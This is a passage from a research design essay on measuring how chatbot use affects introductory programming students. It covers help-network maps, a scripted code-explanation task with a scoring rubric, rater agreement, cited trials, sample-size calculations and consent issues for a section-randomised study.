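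*TRACE* (2025) describes a system that calculates one contribution score from code changes, who last edited each line, tasks created or resolved, and reviews of teammates' code. *LLM Contribution Summarization in Software Projects* (2025) offers some support for this approach, citing a study by Bufardi in which repository contributions had a strong positive correlation with teammates' ratings. But both measures may mainly reflect how much work a student handed in. *Implementing version control with Git and GitHub as a learning objective* (2020) is more cautious. It notes that a lack of commits can be a warning sign but that the number of commits is a poor measure of quality, and it recommends that teachers also use peer ratings.

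### Maps of who asks whom for help

A help map covers conversations that leave no written record. Once a week, students go through a class list and tick the people they asked for help and the people who asked them. The researcher draws an arrow from each asker to each helper, then counts how many people each student asked, how many asked that student, and how many students have no arrows. This can reveal a loss that an average would hide. For example, if 100 students make 200 requests both before and after chatbots arrive, the average stays at two requests each even if 30 students now ask nobody.

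Each request involves two students, so researchers can check the reliability of their reports by comparing them. If Ana ticks that she asked Ben, Ben should tick that Ana asked him. This works only if both fill in the form. If a random 70% of the class does so, researchers can check only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs.

Students may also leave out requests that embarrassed them, since asking for help has what Hou and colleagues call a social cost. The map also shows the same arrow whether Ben spent half an hour explaining loops to Ana or pasted her question into a chatbot.

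### How chatbots change what these measures show

Before chatbots, a clear, tactful message was reasonable evidence that its author could write one. Now the author may have asked a chatbot to write a polite message telling a teammate that his code is broken. Peer feedback has the same problem. In CATME, a peer-evaluation tool, teachers can require students to justify their ratings with written comments. If a student has a chatbot write these comments, a grade for tact will reflect the chatbot's writing.

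Assessing how students work instead of the finished product only partly solves this. Bernstein and colleagues point out that AI increasingly helps with the process too, for example by breaking a problem into smaller parts. A teacher who marks a team's written plan or code reviews may still be marking a chatbot's work.

Counts of questions have also become ambiguous because a student who asks people less often may be turning to the chatbot instead or may be getting stuck less often. Suppose a student used to get stuck ten times a week and asked a person four of those times, but now asks a person only once a week. If she still gets stuck ten times, the share of problems she takes to a person has fallen from 40% to 10%, which suggests displacement. If the chatbot catches her mistakes early and she gets stuck only three times, the share is 33%, and her habits have hardly changed. The forum has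 one post from her in both cases. A short weekly diary of when students got stuck and what they did next could tell the two cases apart, although it would be self-reported.

Project grades have never measured teamwork very well, and they are a worse measure now that two strong students can use chatbots to finish a third student's work. Scores on the same questionnaire, log or grading scheme may also change after chatbots are introduced because the measure works differently, even if students' behaviour hasn't changed.

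### Recorded talk

Chatbots complicate measurement less when students talk face to face. A researcher records a pair, divides the recording into utterances and has trained raters label each one, for example as a question, a proposal or a reason for a proposal. The score can be the number or share of utterances of each type. Daryanto and colleagues used this method to show that students with a shared AI gave reasons more often than those with separate ones. Simply counting all utterances would have hidden this difference.

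When students are scored on a recorded conversation, each student's score depends partly on their partner. A student who explains well may say little to a partner who talks constantly or understands everything immediately. Friends can leave things unsaid, so their talk may seem thinner than that of strangers. Students who know they are being recorded may also be more polite than usual. If they can choose whether to open a chatbot during the recording, their talk shows how they prefer to work but not what they could do without it.

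### Explaining a program to someone who cannot see it

Giving every student the same partner and the same problem helps measure what each one can do. Medical schools already do this with simulated patients, people trained to play the same case for each student. A computing course could use this method without chatbots, so that the test measures the student's own skills.

In this version, the student has a short Python program that calculates library fines in cents:

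```
def fine(days_late):
    total = 0
    for day in range(1, days_late):
        total = total + 20
    return total
```

The partner, a trained assistant whom the student has never met, cannot see the program. She has the library's rules, which the student cannot see. Borrowers pay 20 cents for every day a book is late, including the first, up to 200 cents. The library records early returns as negative numbers of days and charges nothing for them. She also has two complaints: a book three days late cost 40 cents instead of 60, and one 15 days late cost 280 instead of 200.

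The student first reads the program alone for three minutes and writes down what it returns for a book three days late. The researcher scores this answer separately and explains the program to anyone who got it wrong. Otherwise, a student's muddled explanation could just mean that they don't know Python.

The pair then has 15 minutes to talk and fix the program. The loop stops a day early because `range(1, 3)` contains only 1 and 2. The program also has no maximum. Changing the loop to `range(days_late)` and the last line to `return min(total, 200)` corrects both faults. The student can find the first fault by working through an example, but will learn about the maximum only by talking to the partner.

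The partner follows a script. After the first explanation, she says, "So for three days it adds 20 three times", which is wrong. Later she asks what `range` means. Near the end, she suggests dropping the loop and multiplying the days by 20, up to the maximum. This would work for late books, but a borrower who returned a book two days early would get a fine of −40 cents. If the student has not asked for the rules after five minutes, she reads them out so that every student can discuss the repair.

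Two raters then listen to the recording and give 0, 1 or 2 points in each area:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The partner could not tell what the program does | Gives the purpose, but leaves out or muddles an important step | Gives the steps in order, with an example the partner could follow |
| Checking of understanding | Never checks and misses the partner's mistake | Only asks "OK?", or notices the mistake late | Asks the partner to predict a result, or corrects the mistake at once |
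| Response to questions | Ignores the question or repeats the same words | Answers only part of it, or uses terms the partner doesn't know | Answers it, and tries other words if she is still unsure |
| Shared decisions | Decides alone, or accepts her idea without discussion | Asks what she thinks, but gives no reason for the choice | Compares the repairs with her, gives reasons and gets her agreement |

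For example, "it goes through the days and adds the fine" earns one point for clarity, because the partner cannot tell how many times the program adds 20. "If the book is three days late, it counts day one and day two and then stops, so it adds 20 twice" earns two points. Whether the repaired program works is a separate result, because a student might fix it silently and then announce the answer.

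The two raters work separately, and neither knows how much the student uses chatbots or which experimental group the student was in. The partner should not know either. If a student mentions ChatGPT, someone other than the raters should cut that remark before the raters hear it.

There is good evidence for this kind of test in medicine. In *Simulated-patient evaluations during formative interviews predict exam performance better than self-reported empathy*, Carrard, Bourquin and colleagues (2026) followed 468 third-year and 399 fifth-year students in Lausanne. Simulated patients rated the students after practice interviews, partly on a four-item form covering their response to the patient's feelings and needs, the structure of the interview, and verbal and non-verbal expression. These ratings predicted how experts later scored the students in practical exams. Students' self-reported empathy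 also predicted exam scores, but not once the researchers accounted for the simulated patients' ratings. A programming course could likewise have the partner fill in the scoring guide, which would take a minute or two.

The prediction was much stronger in the third year (a standardised effect of 0.54) than in the fifth (0.21). Third-year students had two practice interviews and fifth-year students had only one, which might explain part of the difference, though the interviews were also of different kinds. The exam used eight situations. A student may be unlucky with a single program or partner, so a computing course should use at least two tasks. If students take the test before and after a course, they need different programs of similar difficulty each time, in random order.

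The main drawback is staff time. Each conversation takes 15 minutes from the partner and at least 15 from each of the two raters. For 200 students, that comes to at least 150 hours per task, before any training. Gude and colleagues saved time by having the second rater score only a third of the videos. The task also covers only some of the skills teams need. It tests whether a student can explain code to a patient stranger for 15 minutes, but not whether she will tell a friend on her team that he has done no work for three weeks.

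### Agreement between raters

If two raters give the same recording different scores, the result depends on who happened to listen. The simplest check is the percentage of recordings on which they agree, but raters would sometimes agree even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two raters score 50 recordings for checking of understanding:

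| | Rater B: 0 | Rater B: 1 | Rater B: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Rater A: 1 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 22 |
| Rater A: 2 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 11 | 21 | 18 | 50 |

They agree on 8 + 16 + 15 = 39 recordings, so pₒ = 39 ÷ 50 = 0.78. For chance agreement, multiply the two raters' totals for each score and add up the results:

pₑ = (10 × 11 + 22 × 21 + 18 × 18) ÷ 50² = 896 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 0.36

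κ = (0.78 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.66

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all students get the same score. Suppose each rater gives 45 of the 50 students a 1 and the other five a 2, and they agree on 42 recordings. That is 84% agreement, which looks better than before. But chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only 0.11. The raters rarely agree on which students deserve a 2.

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 the same as one between 0 and 1. A weighted version counts a one-point disagreement as half as serious as a two-point one. It gives 0.72 for the table above, because the raters were never two points apart. For total scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation instead, which was 0.69 for the observers in the Norwegian study.

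Two teaching assistants sorted programming projects for Gitinabard and colleagues. Their kappa of 0.88 measures agreement only on the 20 projects they both labelled, and they labelled the rest separately. Raters can begin to score differently over weeks of listening to recordings, so a study should have both raters score some of the same recordings at the end as well as at the start.

Raters can also agree and both be wrong. If both mistake a confident voice for a clear explanation, kappa will be high even though a nervous student who explained everything correctly will get a low score. Rater training should therefore include recordings of fluent students who explain a loop incorrectly and hesitant students who explain it well.

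## A study that tests interaction skills and programming learning together

Studies of chatbots in programming courses usually test how well students program but not how well they work with people. In an early and fairly typical study, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education*, Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič (2024) followed 32 second-year students at the University of Maribor in Slovenia who were learning React, a tool for building web applications. For nine weeks, the students worked on four assignments and could use any chatbot they liked. In week ten, they had two hours to build an application for tracking television shows. They could search Google and read the React documentation but not use chatbots, and two assistants watched to make sure they didn't.

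After getting their grades for this last task, students rated how much they had used chatbots to write code, find bugs and explain things. Those who reported more use on average had lower grades (a correlation of −0.347, p = 0.026). The correlation was similar for finding bugs (−0.360) and writing code (−0.305), but weaker and not significant for explanations (−0.201). These p-values are one-sided, which means they test only for the negative correlation the researchers had predicted. The more usual two-sided p-value for average use would be about 0.052. With 32 students, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that asking for explanations is safer than asking for code.

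The AI-free task was a good choice because it measured the students and not their tools. But students decided for themselves how much to use chatbots, and those who found React hard had more reason to. Suppose chatbots have no effect on learning. Suppose also that students' ability before the course has a correlation of −0.6 with chatbot use and 0.6 with the final grade. If nothing else links use and grades, the correlation between them will be:

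−0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36

That is about what Jošt and colleagues found. They did not look at earlier grades but suggest that later research should. Students also knew their grades when they rated their chatbot use, so those who had done badly may have been more likely to remember relying on a chatbot.

In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University. They randomly gave 75 students early access to a chatbot and a tool that commented on their proofs, while 78 others waited. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next exam, which students took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but the difference was not significant and could plausibly be anywhere from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher.

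Once all students had access to the chatbot, Chen and colleagues compared them by how much they used it. Every 100 additional messages were associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the following exam. Less confident students sent more messages, which is consistent with struggling students seeking more help. The researchers adjusted for confidence and the previous exam score, but some students may have started to fall behind after that exam, and they would probably have sent more messages.

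### Randomised experiments on learning to program

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 people who already knew Python, most of them freelance or professional developers, to work with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. They then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 SD, p = 0.010).

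The effect size and p-value are consistent with each other for two groups of 26. The paper and Anthropic's summary of it both give the difference as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, so they had more practice fixing them.

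A semester of chatbot use may not affect students the same way. The quiz came only minutes after the tasks, so it couldn't show how long the difference lasted. The researchers also told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them less reason to study the code an assistant wrote than students who expect an exam would have.

Another experiment found the opposite when people had a reason to learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. They told students to learn as they would for a college assignment and rewarded correct test answers with lottery tickets. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week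 later, though the second difference was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, since more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules during that test. Excluding everyone who admitted it, the gain was 0.15 SD.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials with students and found an average gain of 0.19 SD on AI-free tests. Three of the 14 were about programming:

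- Bassner and colleagues gave university students in Munich a 90-minute Java exercise. Students with ChatGPT or a tutor that gave hints did better on the exercise than those without AI, but learned about as much (differences of −0.01 and −0.07 SD).
- Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 children and teenagers over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did about as well as the others on a test straight afterwards (−0.05 SD). A week later they did somewhat better at modifying code (0.41 SD), though this was only marginally significant.
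- Lehmann and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments with German university students who were learning Python. ChatGPT users scored 0.25 and 0.42 SD higher, but neither difference was significant by itself.

The evidence on programming is therefore mixed, and a teacher who read only about the Trio experiment would be too worried. None of these experiments had students explain code to another person at the end, so a future study would need to include that and run longer.

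### Assigning sections to different rules

The study proposed here would run for a semester in introductory programming courses with weekly lab sections of about 20 students. Half the sections (the "open" sections) would have unlimited use of a chatbot provided by the course. The other half (the "capped" sections) would have the same chatbot, but with a limit of 25 messages a week and no use during labs. Everything else, including the lectures, homework and team project, would be the same for both groups.

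Students would probably ignore a complete ban, although it would make a clearer comparison. In an Estonian programming course, 87.8% of the students who answered a survey had used AI assistants for the course, according to *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026). In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the paid participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A cap still allows students some AI help late at night, so they may have less reason to break the rules. It also suits the research question, which is about heavy use.

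The two groups should differ only in the cap on chatbot use. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a seven-week pilot with 33 master's students that changed several things at once. Sixteen students used a built-in AI coach, with at most 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI use per session. They also had to write a short reflection each time and label any code that came from AI. The other 17 could use any AI tools as they pleased. If the first group had learned more, the reflections might have been the reason, and a teacher would not know whether to limit chatbots or assign more reflections.

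Heavy chatbot use can also affect classmates who don't use chatbots. If students with and without the cap shared a section, part of any harm would reach both groups, and the difference between them would be smaller than the full effect. Assigning whole sections to the cap would avoid this mixing, though it would be harder and need more people than assigning individual students.

The researchers should pair sections of the same course, ideally with the same teaching assistant and similar meeting times, then toss a coin to decide which section in each pair has the cap. Pairing prevents most of the good teaching assistants from ending up in one group by chance. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* similarly grouped classes by subject and level before assigning them. Students should choose their sections before anyone announces the rules, or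 those who like chatbots will sign up for the sections without the cap.

### Measuring use and skill

In the first week, all students would take an AI-free programming test and an interaction test, in which they explain and repair a short program with an unfamiliar partner. The baseline has to be AI-free too, because a student who let a chatbot answer the first test might get full marks and then fail the second, and her first score would be a poor guide to what she knew at the start. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a semester-long trial of lessons on using AI, had a proctored paper test at the end of an introductory computing course, but students took the first test at home and could use chatbots.

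The course chatbot would log every message during the semester, but the logs would not show when students reach the cap and switch to a free chatbot. Each week, students would therefore report their use of other tools on a form that their teachers never see. They would fill in a help map at the same time, which should include people in other sections because students could easily get round the cap through a friend in an open section.

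At the end, everyone would repeat both tests with new programs. The programming test should cover writing, reading and debugging code, and should count towards the course grade so that nearly everyone takes it. In the study by Nie and colleagues, the exam was optional, and students offered GPT-4 were less likely to take it. Average scores were similar (87.0 with the offer and 86.1 without), but if the offer made weaker students skip the exam, this comparison would make the chatbot look more helpful than it was. The researchers estimated that using GPT-4 raised scores by 6.8 points, but this estimate depended on statistical adjustments for who took the exam and who chose to use the chatbot.

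Students would take both tests again a semester later. A student who relied on a chatbot in her first course may catch up once she has to work in a team, or the gap may widen as the material gets harder. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati studied 68 students in a one-term course on reading research papers. Those who had used chatbots for assignments did worse than the others on the first AI-free midterm, but the difference shrank by the later ones. The students chose whether to use chatbots, so the reason is unclear, but a study with only one early test would have missed the improvement.

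The researchers will need to pay students to come back. Contractor and Reyes paid $5 to those who attended only the first session and $50 to those who attended both, and 97.2% returned a week later. Fewer will return after a semester, particularly among students who have given up computing. The researchers should try hardest to test those students, since losing more of them from one group than from the other would bias the comparison.

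### How many sections

The number of students depends on the smallest effect the study should be able to detect. A difference of 0.3 SD would put the average student in the better group ahead of about 62% of the other group. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (80% power), and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. If students' scores were independent of each other, the number needed in each group would be:

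2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

But students in the same section share a teaching assistant and talk to each other, so their scores tend to be alike. Twenty students in one section therefore give less information than 20 from different ones. Suppose that 5% of the variation in scores lies between sections, an intra-section correlation of 0.05. The required number must then grow by a factor of:

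1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

175 × 1.95 ≈ 340 students, or 17 sections, in each group

The baseline test reduces the number of students needed because it accounts for some of the differences between students that existed before the course. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, the baseline explains 0.5² = 25% of the variation in final scores, so the study needs three quarters as many students. That is about 255 students, or 13 sections, in each group.

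The 0.05 and the 0.5 are assumptions, and a department should check them against old exam results by section. If the intra-section correlation were 0.10, each group would need 19 sections instead of 13. Adding students to existing sections can't replace adding sections, because a section with an excellent teaching assistant is still only one section, however many students it has.

The smallest effect the study must detect changes the number of students needed even more, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, about the size of the fall in loneliness in the two-week break from AI assistants, would take nine times as many students. That means nearly 120 sections in each group and over 4,600 students in all, which a single university is unlikely to manage.

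Pilots can lead researchers to overestimate an effect. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, AI users scored 1.7 SD lower on the quiz. The researchers planned the main study around an effect half that size, and the effect they found was even smaller.

### Two outcomes instead of one

The proposed study has two primary outcomes, the programming score and the interaction score at the end of the semester. If chatbots affected neither, testing each at the 5% level would give up to a 10% chance that at least one looked significant. Holm's correction keeps this chance at or below 5%. The researchers compare the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, only if it is lower, compare the larger one with 0.05. With p-values of 0.01 and 0.04, both results count as significant. With 0.03 and 0.04, neither does, although each would in a study with one outcome.

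To have enough power even if the stricter 0.025 significance threshold applies, the study needs about 21% more students, which raises the number of sections per group from 13 to 16. Two more sections per group would allow for three absent students per section and for the extra uncertainty from having few sections, bringing the total to 36 sections and 720 students.

The interaction test would take the most staff time. At 45 minutes per conversation, one task for 720 students would take 540 hours, and two tasks on each of three occasions would take 3,240 hours. Testing a random half of each section would halve this time, but would raise the smallest effect that the test could reliably detect from 0.30 to about 0.37 SD, which seems reasonable. Having the second rater score only some of the recordings would save more time and reduce precision less.

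Other results, such as confidence, number of people asked for help and scores a semester later, should be secondary. The researchers should publish this list and their planned analysis before they see any data. Otherwise, with two tests, four areas of interaction and several questionnaires, they could nearly always find a significant result to report.

### Students who ignore the rules

Some capped students will use other chatbots, and some students with open access will hardly use any. The main analysis should still compare all students by the rule their section was assigned. If the researchers excluded capped students who broke the cap, they would probably remove many who were struggling, which would make the capped group's results look better than they were.

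This comparison measures the effect of the rule, which is what a teacher deciding on a rule needs to know. The effect of heavy use itself will be larger if the rule changed only some students' behaviour. Suppose that 70% of students in open sections become heavy users and 30% in capped ones do, and that the open group scores 0.10 SD lower on the interaction test. If the rule harmed only those whose use it changed, the effect on them was:

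0.10 ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25 SD

Contractor and Reyes made the same kind of calculation. Students who were allowed to use AI gained 0.28 SD, and about 70% of them used it, so the estimated gain for those whose use changed was 0.41 SD. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial of an AI mathematics tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, found that assignment to the tutor raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The implied effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD.

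The calculation assumes that random assignment worked, that no student would use chatbots heavily only when capped, and that the rule affects scores only by changing whether a student is a heavy user. The last assumption is doubtful if "heavy" means, say, more than 50 messages a week, because a student whom the cap moves from 300 messages to 60 is a heavy user either way. The rule could also discourage students or change their plans, as the mere offer of GPT-4 seems to have done in the online course that Nie and colleagues studied.

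Spillover is a more serious problem for this calculation. Suppose that heavy use lowers a student's own interaction score by 0.15 SD, and that being in an open section lowers everyone's by 0.04 SD because there is less conversation to join. The open group will then score lower by:

0.40 × 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.10 SD

Dividing the 0.10 SD difference by 0.40 again gives 0.25 SD, but the true effect of a student's own use is 0.15 SD. The estimate is too high because the method attributes the whole difference to students whose use changed, even though part of it comes from effects on other students. The 0.10 SD is a fair estimate of the rule's effect on a section, so the researchers should report it first and treat the 0.25 SD with caution.

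### Varying the share of users

To measure spillover directly, researchers could add a third kind of section in which a random half of the students have the cap. Imagine that the average interaction scores, out of 100, came out like this:

| Students without a cap in the section | Average for students without a cap | Average for students with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Half | 47 | 48 |
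| All | 44 | – |

Capped students score 50 when all their classmates are capped but 48 when half are not. Their own rule is the same in both cases, so the two-point difference is spillover from their classmates. Within the mixed sections, students without a cap score only one point lower than those with one. Moving a whole course from the cap to unlimited use would lower scores by six points, but an experiment that assigned individual students within a section would find only the one-point difference, and a reader might conclude that chatbots hardly matter.

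This version needs at least 18 more sections. It would estimate spillover less precisely than the main effect, because each mixed section has only about ten capped students. Capped students may resent classmates who have more chatbot access, or borrow their accounts. It would be sensible to run the simpler study first and add mixed sections only if that study finds a difference worth explaining.

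### What each result would mean

Before looking at either test, the researchers should check that students in the open sections used chatbots much more than students in the capped sections. If capped students used other tools to make up the difference, equal scores would show only that the cap failed.

If the open group did worse at programming but not at interaction, chatbots would have replaced practice at writing and repairing code. Either any conversations students lost would have taught them little about working with people, or the team project would have given them enough practice anyway. The sensible response would be to have students program more without AI, since making them meet more often would not address the problem.

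Of the possible results, teachers are now most likely to miss a lower interaction score with no loss in programming, because exam results would look fine. The help maps could then help explain the lower score. If open students had also asked fewer people for help from the first weeks onwards, displacement would be a likely explanation. If they had asked as many people as before, the cause might be mediation, in which classmates pass on a chatbot's answers. Students in a course with this result could keep their chatbots and do more code reviews with each other.

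If chatbot use harmed both programming learning and interaction skills, the result would be harder to interpret, because weaker programming could lower the interaction scores. Telling students what the program does before they explain it reduces this problem, but students who have only just been told will probably still explain it less well. Adjusting the interaction scores for final programming scores would not solve the problem, because chatbots may have affected the programming scores too. The scores for checking the partner's understanding and for making decisions together would be more informative, because they depend less on knowing Python.

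If neither score differed significantly, the conclusion would depend on the margin of error. With 36 sections and nearly everyone tested, an estimate of zero would have a margin of about 0.2 SD either way, or slightly more for an interaction test given to half the students. This would make large harm from one semester unlikely, but it would not rule out a loss of 0.1 SD per semester, which could add up to a considerable loss over a degree.

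Chatbots might also improve one or both scores, so the tests should be two-sided, unlike those in the Slovenian study. The researchers should compare the two effects directly before claiming that chatbots harm one skill more than the other, because p-values of 0.01 for programming and 0.07 for interaction could come from effects of almost the same size.

### Fairness and consent

An experiment in a compulsory course can be unfair to students who would prefer the other rule. It is easier to defend when nobody knows which rule is better, as the mixed evidence on programming suggests. Still, random assignment should not lower a student's grade. Homework completed with unlimited help will probably earn higher marks, so it should count for little, or teachers should grade each group separately. Students who need a chatbot because of a disability should be exempt from the cap, but researchers should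 still analyse their results with the group their section was assigned to.

Students can't easily opt out of the rule for their section, but they can refuse to let researchers use their data. Someone other than their teacher should ask for their consent, and the teacher should not learn who refused until after grading. Researchers need separate consent for the recordings because voices are hard to make anonymous.

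The trial at 19 universities handled much of this well. Everyone in a class had the same access to its AI tools, whether or not they agreed to share data. Instructors in the control group waited a term, and all of them introduced the tools the next time they taught. Students in classes with AI tools scored 0.32 SD higher on proctored exams, though the true gain could plausibly be as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.59 SD. Instructors had designed the tools for their own classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of unlimited use of an ordinary chatbot.

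On average, 79.4% of students in a class agreed to share their data, but in a quarter of classes 60% or fewer did. The researchers removed the individual scores of students who refused, but only in classes that had the AI tools. If weaker students refused more often, this would make the tools look better than they were. Class averages, which included all students, showed a somewhat smaller gain of 0.26 SD. The difference may have other causes, but a new study should treat refusals the same way in both groups.

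Giving capped students unlimited chatbot access as soon as the course ends is fair to them, but it conflicts with the test a semester later. That test would then compare students who started heavy use early with students who started late. This may be acceptable, because extending the cap for another semester would be hard to justify and probably impossible to enforce.

### What one instructor can do

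If an instructor with six sections gives three of them the cap, no result can be significant at the 5% level in a randomization test. There are only 20 ways to choose three sections out of six, so even if all three capped sections did better than all three open ones, a result at least that extreme in either direction would happen by chance 10% of the time (2 of 20). Other methods rely on more assumptions and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 SD or larger.

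The staggered access that Chen and colleagues used is more practical. One instructor can randomly give half the class a course chatbot after the first midterm and the rest after the second, with an AI-free exam in between, so nobody goes without it for long. But students in that study could use other AI tools for homework and talk to classmates with early access, so the real difference between the groups was probably smaller than the design suggests. Adding a 15-minute conversation with a stranger before the second group got access would have made the study a small test of interaction skill as well.

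Students can also take turns working with and without a chatbot, as they did in a C course in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025). In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), 11 teaching assistants and their sections took turns using an AI tool for giving feedback on writing. Both designs need fewer people, but they are poor at detecting a gradual loss of skill, as is the design of the web development course in which every student tried all three ways of working.

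Comparing one year's exam results with the next takes the least work. Fowles and colleagues checked their new chatbot rules this way and found that average exam scores differed by less than 2.5 percentage points. An instructor could do the same for interaction skill by recording a few dozen students each year on the same kind of task, starting before any change in the rules. Other things also change between years, so a difference would be only weak evidence that the rules caused it.

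Several instructors could achieve more by agreeing on the same two tests and the same cap. Six instructors with six sections each would together have the 36 sections the full study needs, and each would organise tests for only 120 students.
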